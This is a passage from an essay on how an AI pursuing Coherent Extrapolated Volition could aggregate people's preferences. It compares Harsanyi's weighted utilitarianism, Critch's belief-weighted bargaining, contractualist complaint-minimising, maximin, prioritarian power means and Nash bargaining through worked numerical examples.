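Goertzel also uses people's actual volitions instead of extrapolated ones. He changes Yudkowsky's story about Fred so that Fred wants to marry Susie, believes that sex appeal is a bad reason to marry, and is drawn to her because she reminds him of his mother. The AI might conclude that Fred doesn't really want to marry her, by the same reasoning that left killing Steve out of his volition. Goertzel would be extremely wary of an AI that told people such things, so he counts both the wish to marry and the wish to kill as part of Fred's volition. He suggests that the AI could keep out some of the worst wishes by using only the goals people have in a reflective frame of mind.

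He supports his caution with experiments on a reasoning program. When the program repaired inconsistent beliefs by replacing them one at a time, it sometimes ended up with beliefs very different from the original ones, even though a consistent set existed that was close to the original. If extrapolation works like this, it could take people far from what they value for no good reason. An AI that searched directly for a nearby consistent set would avoid the problem.

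More seriously, average similarity ignores how much people have at stake. Ed Porter, a commenter on Goertzel's post, pointed out that a desire that matters a lot to a minority should sometimes outweigh one that matters less to the majority. A sum of utilities takes account of this.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Early utilitarians thought we should add up everyone's wellbeing, but gave little reason for adding it rather than combining it some other way. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies for each person affected, but didn't try to justify the summing. Harsanyi (1955) tried to justify it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

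He assumed that each person's preferences follow expected utility theory, which sets conditions on how people choose among prospects, including gambles. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states two of these conditions. Independence means that if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. Continuity means that if one prospect is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is better than the second, and another is worse.

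Anyone who meets these conditions and can rank every pair of prospects consistently chooses as if they had given each outcome a number and picked the prospect with the highest average, weighted by probability. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. We can measure Ann's utilities by setting her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 100. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of her best and a 30% chance of her worst, the third outcome has a utility of 70.

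Harsanyi also assumed that whoever decides for the group, here the AI, follows expected utility theory. Under his last premise, the Pareto principle, the AI must rank one prospect at least as high as another if everyone in the group does, and strictly higher if at least one of them also strictly prefers it.

It follows that the AI must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The proof goes roughly like this:

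1. Since people judge prospects by expected utility, we can describe any prospect by a list of the expected utilities it gives to each person.
2. If two prospects have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so the AI must be indifferent too. The value it gives a prospect therefore depends only on the list.
3. Suppose the AI flips a coin between two prospects. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between what they would get from one and from the other. Since the AI also follows expected utility theory, the value it gives the coin flip must be halfway between the values it gives the two prospects. The same goes for gambles with other odds.
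4. So whenever everyone's utilities move a certain fraction of the way from one list to another, the AI's value moves by the same fraction. One more point for Ann must then add the same amount to that value however well off she already is, and however well off everyone else is. Only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, works like this.

In symbols, the AI ranks each outcome *x* by

*w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

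where *w*ᵢ is the weight on person *i*. If the weights are equal, this is the same as averaging. For the ten people in groups X, Y and Z, the totals are 680 for A, 600 for B, 560 for C and 450 for D, so the AI picks A.

An AI that uses maximin breaks Harsanyi's rules. Suppose it is choosing for Ann and Ben, and one outcome gives Ann 100 and Ben 0, another gives Ann 0 and Ben 100, and a third gives each of them 10. The AI values each outcome at the utility of whoever is worst off, so it values the three at 0, 0 and 10. It also values a coin flip between the first two at 0, so it picks the third. But the coin flip would give Ann and Ben an expected utility of 50 each, so both would prefer it. The essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* concludes that people who don't like adding utilities should learn to like it, because any alternative can lead the AI to a choice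 that is bad for everyone.

This is a strong argument, but "bad for everyone" is a little misleading. Ann and Ben both prefer the coin flip beforehand, but once the coin has landed, one of them has 0 and would much rather have had the 10. Someone who values equality in itself could therefore reject the Pareto principle for gambles, as Greaves notes, and still accept it when there is no risk.

Another way to avoid Harsanyi's conclusion is to deny that people's preferences are as orderly as he assumed. A person whose volition is in what Yudkowsky calls a muddle may be unable to rank some pairs of prospects. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) belongs to a line of work that represents such a person's preferences with several utility functions instead of one. CEV might need a similar approach if extrapolation leaves people undecided.

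### What the weights could be

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* points out that Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights. Everyone's weight has to be positive, but some people's could be tiny. Suppose everyone in X and Y has a weight of 1. The AI then picks C instead of A if each member of Z has a weight above 2.5, and D if that weight is above 12. Someone who prefers C can therefore accept every premise and give Z more weight.

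They would then have to keep the same weights in every other choice, including those where Z is already better off than everyone else. Maximin instead favours whoever is worst off at the time.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses a weaker Pareto principle, which requires only that the AI be indifferent between two options when everyone else is. This allows negative weights, so if everyone except a sociopath were indifferent, the AI could prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wanted.

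Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. In it, you choose an outcome without knowing which of the ten people you will be, with an equal chance of being each. Outcome A gives you a 50% chance of 100, a 30% chance of 60 and a 20% chance of nothing. Its expected utility is 68, which is the average, so if you maximise expected utility you will choose as an averaging AI would. The philosopher John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but thought people would choose by maximin, which picks D. To do the calculation, you have to be able to compare being a member of X with being a member of Z.

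Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, derive weighted averages differently. They assume that when two groups merge, the combined group must prefer whatever both groups preferred. If people's preferences can be added and differ enough, then either each person has a fixed weight that doesn't depend on who else is in the group, or people have ranks and the group ignores everyone below the highest rank present. Ranks are ruled out if the combined group must also side with one subgroup whenever the other is indifferent. The AI could then combine preferences person by person or country by country and get the same result, as long as each country had the total weight of its people.

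### When people have different beliefs

Harsanyi's proof also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. If Ann thinks a coin is fair and Ben thinks it nearly always lands heads, his expected utility for the coin flip won't be halfway between his utilities for the two results, and step 3 fails. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that when people differ in both beliefs and values, a group can't in general both respect their unanimous preferences and have consistent beliefs and utilities of its own. Economists who want to keep adding utilities have had to weaken one of these two requirements.

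Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what this means for an AI that serves several people. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from a whole one. Neither cares what colour the cake looks to the robot, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

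A robot that adds their utilities with fixed weights won't do this. If the weights are equal, it sees the cake and splits it, because splitting gives a total of 40 and giving it all to one of them gives 30. Critch proves that no fixed weights give both Alice and Bob as much expected utility as the bet does, judged by their own beliefs. To avoid arrangements that both would want to change, the robot has to judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. If it starts with equal weights and sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the cake.

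A later paper, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), compares this to a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Alice and Bob need not care about his birth year for its own sake, but whoever is holding their $100 has to know it to pay the right person.

CEV solves much of this problem. Arbital's version asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. If this gives everyone the AI's own probabilities, Alice and Bob will agree about the colour and have nothing to bet on. Critch proves that Harsanyi's fixed weights apply again when people share the same beliefs. There is also a good reason to correct people's beliefs before combining their values. Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts. A lucky guess about a cake doesn't seem to give Bob a better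 claim to eat it. Pitis adds that when the AI knows more than the people it serves, settling their bets is worse for the group. In the cake example, the bet leaves someone with nothing and gives a total of 30 instead of 40.

Giving extrapolated people the AI's evidence may not remove all their disagreements, because people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they began with different ideas of what was likely. Critch's result concerns disagreements that survive after everyone has learned what the others believe. To remove these, the AI would have to give extrapolated people its conclusions as well as its evidence, and its own starting assumptions would then affect what everyone wants.

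People also have to decide whether to accept CEV based on their current beliefs. In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow, while Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Both would like an AI that favours Alice's values if the Horsemen appear and Bob's if they don't. Critch worries that if a shared AI isn't attractive enough, people or nations will each build their own. But CEV already gives Alice some of what she wants, because she can hope, like the al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's essay, that extrapolation will lead the other side to agree with her.

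People can differ in patience without being mistaken, so more knowledge wouldn't remove those differences. Pitis gives an example of someone who values work and play, and the arithmetic is the same if one AI serves two people. Suppose one person gets 0.5 from each day the AI spends on play, but halves that value for each day of delay. The other gets 0.3 from each day of work and discounts it by only 10% for each day of delay. Adding their values gives 1.00 for playing forever, 3.00 for working forever, and 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow. So the AI plays today. Tomorrow the totals are the same, so it plays again, and it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans. It could avoid this by remembering what it has already done and reducing the impatient person's weight over time, but then the weights would no longer be fixed.

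### Giving people a fair chance

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's theorem ignores whether people are treated fairly. Suppose the AI has one dose of a medicine that Ann and Ben need equally. The total utility is the same whoever gets it, so an averaging AI is indifferent between giving it to Ann and to Ben. By step 3 of the proof, it must also be indifferent between doing either and flipping a coin. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives both of them a chance. Yudkowsky presumably suggested flipping a coin over the juice for a similar reason, but an averaging AI would have no reason to flip one.

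Defenders of averaging can reply that people care about being treated fairly, so their utilities should include fairness. If Ben would mind losing a coin flip less than being passed over, these are two different outcomes for him, and the coin flip has the higher total. But if he cares only about the medicine, CEV has no obvious grounds for counting fairness as something he wants.

Diamond's view also has a problem with consistency. Suppose the AI prefers flipping a coin to choosing who gets the dose. It flips the coin and Ann wins. The AI can now give her the dose or flip again, and if it still prefers flipping, it will never give anyone the dose. To stop, it has to treat a dose that Ann won fairly as different from a dose it simply gave her. Once it does, it can prefer the coin flip without breaking Harsanyi's rules. So Diamond's case probably doesn't refute averaging, though it suggests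 that the AI should consider how it reaches an outcome as well as who ends up with what.

### What the utilities measure

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that he had shown anything about adding up wellbeing. Alice's utilities of 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one mean only that she would be indifferent between half a cake and a two-thirds chance of a whole one. Maybe the second half would do her less good because she would be getting full. Or maybe both halves would do her equal good and she dislikes risk. In that case half a cake might do her 15 units of good and a whole one 30, and if the same is true of Bob, splitting the cake does no more good than giving it all to one of them. But an AI that added their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities would still split it.

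Sen therefore complained that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). Weymark added that even the use of a sum is partly a convention. If we squared every utility in the table, the numbers would still rank each person's outcomes correctly. The AI could keep making the same choices, but we would have to describe it as adding the square roots of the new numbers.

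Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by starting with someone who ranks riskless outcomes by adding up wellbeing, measured in some independent way. They then ask whether this person can extend the ranking to gambles while obeying Harsanyi's conditions. The cake example shows why this is difficult if wellbeing and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility differ. Suppose half a cake gives Alice or Bob 15 units of wellbeing and a whole one gives 30. Someone who adds up wellbeing is indifferent between splitting the cake, giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob, and so must also be indifferent between splitting it and flipping a coin for it. But Alice and Bob both prefer half a cake, which has a utility of 20 for each of them, to a coin flip with an expected utility of 15. By the Pareto principle, this person must then prefer to split the cake, which contradicts their indifference.

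Fleurbaey and Mongin prove this in general, if people's preferences are diverse enough. Anyone who adds up wellbeing and accepts Harsanyi's conditions must measure wellbeing on the same scale as von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. This is an impressive reply, but it won't persuade someone who would rather give up one of the conditions. A person who thinks only the good done matters could say that Alice and Bob's dislike of risk gives the AI no reason to split the cake.

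Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. In her view, early utilitarians had no definite way of saying how much more one improvement in wellbeing was worth than another, so Harsanyi was giving their idea a precise meaning rather than replacing one precise idea with another. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, later granted that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that two of Harsanyi's defenders had pointed out, though he didn't think their proposal succeeded.

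The objection matters less for CEV than for utilitarianism, because the AI is supposed to give people what they want, whether or not it is good for them. But the AI still needs to know how strongly they want things. If it infers this from their attitudes to gambles, a cautious person and a bold one who care equally about something may have different amounts of influence.

### The utility monster

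The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose an eleventh person gets nothing from outcomes A to D, but gets 2,000 from a fifth outcome in which the other ten get nothing. The fifth outcome's total is higher than A's 680, so an AI that weighted everyone equally would choose it and sacrifice the other ten people for the eleventh.

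A defender of averaging could say that no such person exists. CEV starts with the people alive now, who are probably similar enough that nobody gains thousands of times as much as others from the same things. This partly answers the objection, but extrapolation might make people less alike.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* recommends putting everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them. If each person's best outcome counts as 1 and their worst as 0, the monster can add no more than 1 to the total, and the other ten easily outweigh it. The theorem allows this because it leaves the weights open. But if the monster really would gain far more than the others, an AI that rescaled its utilities would ignore most of what the monster had at stake, and the main attraction of averaging people's evaluations was that it took account of what they have at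 stake.

Rescaling also doesn't help Z. On the new scale, the original four outcomes total 6.8 for A, about 6.2 for B, 4.9 for C and 2 for D. The AI still picks A, and the two members of Z still get nothing, even though nobody in X or Y is a monster.

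## The view that it should leave people least dissatisfied

The two members of Z can complain that outcome A gives them nothing, although the AI could have given each of them 45. The high average doesn't answer this complaint, because the gains that raise the average all go to other people. On the third view, the AI should choose the outcome that leaves people with the least to complain about.

Leaving people least dissatisfied could mean minimizing the number of complaints, their total severity, or the severity of the worst one, and the AI would choose differently in each case. One version is meant to avoid measuring complaints by having the AI look for an outcome that everybody accepts.

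### Enough of everyone's view

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, renamed Goertzel's alternative to CEV from Coherent Aggregated Volition to Coherent Blended Volition, because people had taken the old name to mean an average of different views. Averaging is only one way to aggregate views, but the mistake was understandable, since average similarity was one of the criteria in Goertzel's original proposal.

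Goertzel and Pitt borrow the idea of a conceptual blend from research on creativity. A blend is a new idea that combines key features of several others and makes sense as a whole. A houseboat, for example, has the bedrooms of a house and the hull of a boat, and averaging the two would not produce one. Values might blend in a similar way. If one person wants no animal to suffer and another wants to go on hunting, an average might be half as much hunting, which neither wants, while a blend might be hunting convincing mechanical deer instead of live ones.

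People would do the blending themselves, whereas under CEV the AI would do it for them. Goertzel and Pitt model the process on a method that negotiators used in South Africa at the end of apartheid, in which opponents work through possible futures together in great detail. This builds trust and draws attention away from the abstract principles that divide people. If Armstrong is right that people differ less over concrete matters than over distant ideals, the method should help. Audrey Tang later applied the term "coherent blended volition" to an online consultation in Taiwan about Uber. According to Nishio's notes, *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan*, four groups of opinion merged into two within days. But agreeing on how to regulate taxis is much easier than agreeing on what to do with the future.

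A blend succeeds only if everyone agrees that it captures "enough of the essence of their own view". Elsewhere in the paper, Goertzel and Pitt ask only that people agree to some extent, but LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* adopts the strict reading that every person must agree. If each of the ten people in groups X, Y and Z regards 40 as enough, outcomes C and D both pass, and the AI needs another rule to choose between them. If they all insist on 50, no outcome passes.

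The strict reading also gives everyone a veto, which favours people who are hard to please. If members of Z accept 40 and members of X insist on 60, only C passes. If members of X insist on 70, they block C too, and no blend passes.

### Complaints that others can reasonably dismiss

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, offers an answer to people who hold out. In his chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he proposes that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon was writing about how people should treat one another, but we can also ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the AI's choice when everybody is looking for an outcome that all can accept. He thinks it would be unreasonable to reject something because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. By that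 standard, a member of X can't block C just by demanding 70.

Scanlon asks what people could reasonably reject, not what they would accept, because unusually self-sacrificing people might accept severe hardship for the sake of others even when they could reasonably refuse it. Under CEV, by contrast, if the members of Z gladly gave up everything for X, their utility for A would already include their gladness, so they would have no complaint left.

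He applies this to averages by imagining a group he calls the Losers, who are extremely badly off under the arrangement with the highest average. The average might be high only because many people do very slightly better while a few do much worse. The Losers can then object, and their objection could be answered by pointing to another person who would lose as much under the alternative, but not by pointing to the average.

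Scanlon doesn't always side with the worst-off, though. On his view, a person's complaint is stronger the worse off they are and the more they stand to gain. He gives no formula, but the outcomes in the table might compare as follows. Each member of Z would lose 40 if the AI chose A over C and end up with nothing, while each member of X would lose 40 if it chose C over A but still have 60. Z has the stronger complaint, so C is better. C also beats B, because Z would lose 20 under B while X and Y would lose only 10 under C. But moving from C to D would take 15 points from everyone in X and Y to give each member of Z another 5, and X and Y could reasonably reject that. C therefore seems to beat each of the other outcomes in pairwise comparisons.

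These comparisons weigh one person's complaint against one other person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people must object on their own behalf and can't add their complaints together. But they can object to how a burden came to fall on them, as well as to its size. Someone who suffers under a rule that assigns burdens by race can complain of disrespect, even if drawing lots would have burdened just as many people. An AI that considered only utilities would miss this complaint unless people's own values included it.

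Rawls went further than Scanlon in favouring the worst-off. In his version of Harsanyi's thought experiment, people choose their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or interests. They judge each arrangement as if they would be the worst-off person in it. Economists usually apply this rule to utilities, which gives maximin, but Rawls himself was concerned with a society's basic institutions.

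Rawls also objected to adding up gains and losses across people, and this objection doesn't depend on the veil. It makes sense for me to suffer at the dentist's today to avoid toothache next month, because I get the benefit. But when the AI makes Z suffer to benefit X, Z gets nothing in return. Rawls complained that utilitarians ignore this "separateness of persons".

Scanlon preferred this kind of argument to the one about the veil of ignorance. In his chapter, he objects that Harsanyi and Rawls both ask what a single self-interested person would choose instead of what people can justify to one another. Imagining that you don't know who you are, or that an enemy will assign your place in society, helps you check that you haven't ignored anyone. But a gamble that is sensible for one self-interested person could still leave somebody with a reasonable complaint.

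### Five rules and their results

To turn the third view into instructions for an AI, someone has to say what counts as dissatisfaction. It might mean having a low utility. It might also mean having a large shortfall, which is how far an outcome falls below the best available one by a person's own values. The best available utility is 100 for X, 70 for Y and 45 for Z. Five plausible rules give these results:

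| Rule | A | B | C | D | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people at 70 or above | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Fewest people at 30 or below | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | C and D |
| Smallest total shortfall | 120 | 200 | 240 | 350 | A |
| Smallest largest shortfall | 45 | 30 | 40 | 55 | B |
| Highest utility for the worst-off (maximin) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 45 | D |

Each outcome wins or ties for first under at least one rule, so "leave people least dissatisfied" isn't yet an instruction an AI could follow.

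Averaging gives the smallest total shortfall. If everybody could have their own favourite outcome, their utilities would add up to 800. The total shortfall is 800 minus the total utility, so it is smallest exactly when the total utility is largest. The same reasoning holds for any set of people and outcomes. In *Should Losses Count*, Voorhoeve makes the same point about adding up complaints in general. So someone who wants the AI to minimise dissatisfaction, measured as total shortfall, wants it to average.

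### How averages minimise dissatisfaction

Averaging people's answers, as opposed to their utilities, also minimises dissatisfaction of a certain kind. Imagine that five people have to decide how many hectares of a park to leave as forest, and that they want 0, 0, 10, 20 and 100. They could choose the mean of these numbers, which is 26, or the median, the middle number when they are in order, which is 10. They could also choose the midpoint between the lowest and the highest, which is 50. Each is best by one measure of how far the result is from what people want:

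| Choice | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (10) | 120 | 8,400 | 90 |
| Mean (26) | 148 | 7,120 | 74 |
| Midpoint (50) | 220 | 10,000 | 50 |

The median has the smallest total distance because any move away from it takes the result further from three people and nearer to only two. With squared distances, each person's influence on the result is proportional to their distance from it. At 26, the distances of the four people who want less forest add up to 26 + 26 + 16 + 6 = 74, which equals the distance of the one who wants more, so their influences balance. The midpoint minimises the largest distance because it is equally far from the two extremes. The three people between them don't affect it.

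If each person loses one point of utility for every hectare between the result and what they want, an AI that averaged utilities would choose the median, 10. If they lose the square of that distance, it would choose the mean, 26. Anyone who recommends the mean is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that being twice as far from what you want is four times as bad. An AI that used maximin would choose 50 in both cases.

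The mean, midpoint and median also differ in how much influence they give to extreme views. If the person who wants 100 hectares wanted 200 instead, and the park were big enough, the mean would rise to 46 and the midpoint to 100, while the median would stay at 10. Exaggerating wouldn't sway an AI that could read people's volitions, but a person who sincerely held an extreme view would move the mean or midpoint just as far.

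### Counting satisfied and dissatisfied people

The two rules that count people need a line between satisfied and dissatisfied, and small changes to it can alter the result. If people are satisfied at 70 or above, B satisfies the most. If the line is 75, A does. At 60, A, B and C tie with eight people each, and at 45, D wins because it satisfies everyone. Nothing in the table determines where the line should be.

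As in the pizza example, counting dissatisfied people also ignores how dissatisfied they are. Outcomes A and B tie because each leaves two people at 30 or below, even though members of Z get 20 from B and nothing from A. The AI would have no reason to help anyone whom it couldn't raise above the threshold.

A defender could let people decide for themselves when an outcome becomes unacceptable to them. This works best when the outcomes are terrible. The encyclopedia describes a choice, based on an example of Derek Parfit's, between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people each suffering it for a hundred years less a day. If we compare complaints one at a time, the single person has the largest, so we should let the million suffer, which seems clearly wrong. Both fates are unacceptable to whoever suffers them, so it is better to minimise the number of people who suffer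 an unacceptable fate.

In most disagreements, though, people dislike a result to varying degrees, with no sharp point at which it becomes unacceptable, so the AI would have to invent one.

### Minimising the largest complaint

Comparing the sizes of complaints avoids an arbitrary line and can also avoid some of maximin's mistakes. In one of Voorhoeve's examples, a council can either improve a park for Bob or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view of the ocean. If it improves the park, Ann has a wellbeing of 49 and Bob has 52. If it removes the wall, Ann has 79 and Bob has 48. Under maximin, the council should improve the park, because the worst-off person then has 49 instead of 48. But Ann would lose 30 points if the council chose the park, while Bob would lose only 4 if it removed the wall, and both are already moderately well off. Ann therefore has the larger complaint, and removing the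 wall seems right.

Voorhoeve nevertheless rejects the rule of minimising the largest complaint, because of a second example. Nine hundred people live around the coast of a circular island and have a disease that gets worse every day until treated. A driver can take one of two roads to the coast. If he takes the first, one person is treated each day, from day 1 to day 900. If he takes the second, the person who would have been last is treated on day 2, and everyone else waits two days longer. The last person can complain of an extra 898 days if the driver takes the first road, whereas nobody can complain of more than two if he takes the second, so the rule favours the second road.

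But the second road is worse for every place in the queue. The first patient is treated on day 2 instead of day 1, the last, who is now a different person, on day 901 instead of day 900, and every place between them also comes a day later. Voorhoeve appeals to a principle called Anonymous Pareto, which says that an outcome is better if it is better for at least one position and worse for none, whoever occupies them. The principle is persuasive when luck determines who comes where. He is less sure about a version in which both roads give waits of 1 to 900 days and only the order changes. The people he asked disagreed about whether the last person's much larger loss should decide the choice.

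A worse problem for CEV is that a utility monster can exploit this rule more easily than it can exploit averaging, even though the rule is intended to protect people from sacrifice. Suppose the table had a fifth outcome, which gave one member of Z 200 and the other nine people nothing. That one person would fall at least 155 short of their best under any of the original four outcomes, while nobody would fall more than 100 short under the new one. An AI that minimised the largest shortfall would therefore choose the new outcome, with an average of only 20, whereas averaging would still pick A. Rescaling everyone's utilities would prevent this, with the same drawback as before.

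Shortfalls also depend on outcomes that nobody chooses. With only the original four outcomes available, the largest shortfall is smallest under B. If the AI discovers that A is impossible, members of X can get at most 70, their complaint against C shrinks from 40 to 10, and the AI switches from B to C. Voorhoeve doesn't think this switch is irrational, since what people lose has changed, but he calls it inconvenient. An AI would have to know the best possible future for each person before it could judge any future, so it couldn't rule out futures by comparing them two at a time.

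Another question is what to do when many people have equally large complaints. The encyclopedia describes six swimmers trapped by the tide, five on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard who can reach only one rock. Each swimmer stands to lose their life, so their complaints are equal and the lifeguard should apparently toss a coin. This would save fewer lives on average, a difficulty Parfit raises in *Justifiability to each person* (2003). Some contractualists reply that each of the five could object to a coin toss because it treats the choice as if that person weren't there. They argue that one claim on each rock cancels out, and the four remaining claims are a reason to save the five.

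That reply works only when the complaints are equal in size. For unequal complaints, the philosopher David Brink suggested letting smaller ones add up against a larger one if they are close enough to it in size. This is sensible for the hundred years of agony, but it doesn't help on the island, where the largest complaint is about 450 times the size of any other. Van Gils (2019) also argues that views of this kind work only when at most two groups have competing claims. The table already has three groups, and humanity would have far more.

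### How much priority the worst-off should have

Maximin doesn't depend on shortfalls, so it avoids the problem with the monster. Its weakness is that it gives the worst-off absolute priority. In the move from C to D, two people gain 5 points each and eight people lose 15 points each. Maximin ranks D above C, and would still do so if a billion other people also lost 15 points each.

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, a review of Rawls's book, Harsanyi (1975) objects to this. He first attacks maximin as a way for one person to make decisions. In his example, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but would have to fly to Chicago the next day. Because the plane might crash, a person who followed maximin would take the dull job, however small the risk, and for the same reason could never cross a street.

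This counts heavily against Rawls's claim that people behind the veil would choose by maximin. A defender could reply that, unlike crossing a street, choosing how a whole society will live forever is a bet nobody can repeat. That might justify more caution, but it is hard to see how it could justify the unlimited caution that maximin requires.

Harsanyi's other examples don't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. In one, two people have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one of them. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with it. The other is dying of cancer and would live a few more months even with it. Under maximin, the drug goes to the patient with cancer, who is worse off. Harsanyi thinks it should obviously go to the patient it would help more.

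Harsanyi also reports two replies from Rawls. The first is that denying something to a person because others would benefit more treats that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answers that a doctor who gives the drug to someone else isn't using the cancer patient for anything. If she were, giving it to the cancer patient would treat the other patient as a means too, and for a much smaller benefit. Rawls's second reply is that every moral theory goes wrong somewhere, so we should ask which comes closest to being right overall. Harsanyi accepts this for minor details but thinks these examples show a fault in the central principle. He seems right about that, although he grants that the two theories would agree in most ordinary cases.

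Rawls had a more refined version of maximin, which economists call leximin. It compares outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is, and breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. This fixes a defect in maximin, which ranks giving everyone 45 equally with giving Z 45 and everyone else 90. Leximin ranks the second higher. But leximin differs from maximin only when there is a tie, so it still ranks D above C and still gives Bob his park.

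A better reply is to give the worse-off some priority without making it absolute. Two of Parfit's cases, described in the encyclopedia, support this. In the first, a person called Blue faces 100 days of pain, and each of many others faces 10. We can spare Blue all of her pain or spare the others all of theirs. Most people would help Blue, even if the others would suffer more days in total. In the second case, everyone faces 100 days, and we can spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone 10, including Blue. Now it seems better to help everyone, if there are enough of them. Blue could avoid far more pain than any other single person in both cases, so the size of her loss can't explain the difference. The explanation is that she starts out worse off than the others only in the first case.

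Parfit concludes that people have stronger claims the worse off they are, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. On this view, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off, but large enough gains to others can outweigh it.

### A scale from averaging to maximin

The AI could give more or less priority to the worse-off by using a power mean, one of a family of averages that *Coherent Aggregated Volition* lists among its options. For an exponent *p*, the power mean of people's utilities is

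((*u*₁ᵖ + *u*₂ᵖ + … + *u*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average. With an exponent of 0.5, the AI takes the square root of each person's utility, averages the roots, and squares the result. Raising someone's utility from 0 to 25 adds 5 to its square root, while raising it from 75 to 100 adds only about 1.3, so a 25-point gain counts nearly four times as much for the person at the bottom. Lower exponents give the worse-off still more priority.

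The formula doesn't work for an exponent of 0, but as the exponent approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten people means multiplying their utilities together and taking the tenth root. As the exponent falls without limit, the power mean approaches the utility of the worst-off person, which is what maximin looks at. For the four outcomes it gives:

| Exponent | A | B | C | D | Chosen |
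|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 60 | 56 | 45 | A |
| 0.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 55.7 | 45 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.3 | 45 | C |
| −14 | 0 | 22.4 | 44.8 | 45 | D |

Averaging and maximin are therefore points on one scale, with many compromises between them. As the exponent falls, the AI switches from A to B at about 0.6, from B to C at about 0.14, and from C to D only at about −13.5. People who disagreed widely about how much priority to give the worse-off could still agree on C, and only those close to maximin would prefer D. Other numbers would give different ranges, but the example suggests that an AI might not need to know the right exponent exactly.

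This seems to be the best form of the third view. Unlike counting, it takes account of how badly off people are, and it lets large gains to many people outweigh a tiny loss to one, which maximin doesn't allow. It also satisfies Anonymous Pareto for any exponent above 0, so it would have the driver take the first road.

It still conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem, as maximin does. An AI with an exponent of 0.5 would give Ann and Ben 30 each rather than flip a coin to give one of them 100 and the other nothing, although both would prefer the coin flip. Anyone who rejects the Pareto principle for gambles can accept this.

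The power mean also needs a meaningful zero. If we added 100 to everyone's utility for every outcome, averaging would still pick A and maximin would still pick D. But an AI with an exponent of 0 would switch from C to A, because nobody, not even Z, would be near zero any more. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no natural zero, so somebody has to choose one. One candidate is what each person would get if there were no agreement, in which case an exponent of 0 ranks outcomes the same way as the Nash product, a rule for fair bargains.

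## The view that it should follow a fair bargain

People who disagree about what is best can often agree on a deal, because each only has to prefer it to no deal. On the fourth view, the AI should work out the deal extrapolated people would reach if they bargained on fair terms, and carry it out.

A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible outcomes and a baseline, which is what each party gets if they don't agree. A party's gain from an outcome is how much better it is than their baseline, judged by their own values. If Ann would have 20 without a deal and 50 with one, she gains 30. Nobody has a reason to sign a deal that leaves them below their baseline. This rules out some outcomes but usually leaves many, so the parties need a rule for choosing among them.

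### Nash's rule and a rival

John Nash gave the best-known rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He considered two people who can agree on a gamble as well as on a definite outcome, and set four conditions:

1. No other available deal is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
2. If the two people's positions are exactly alike, they gain equally.
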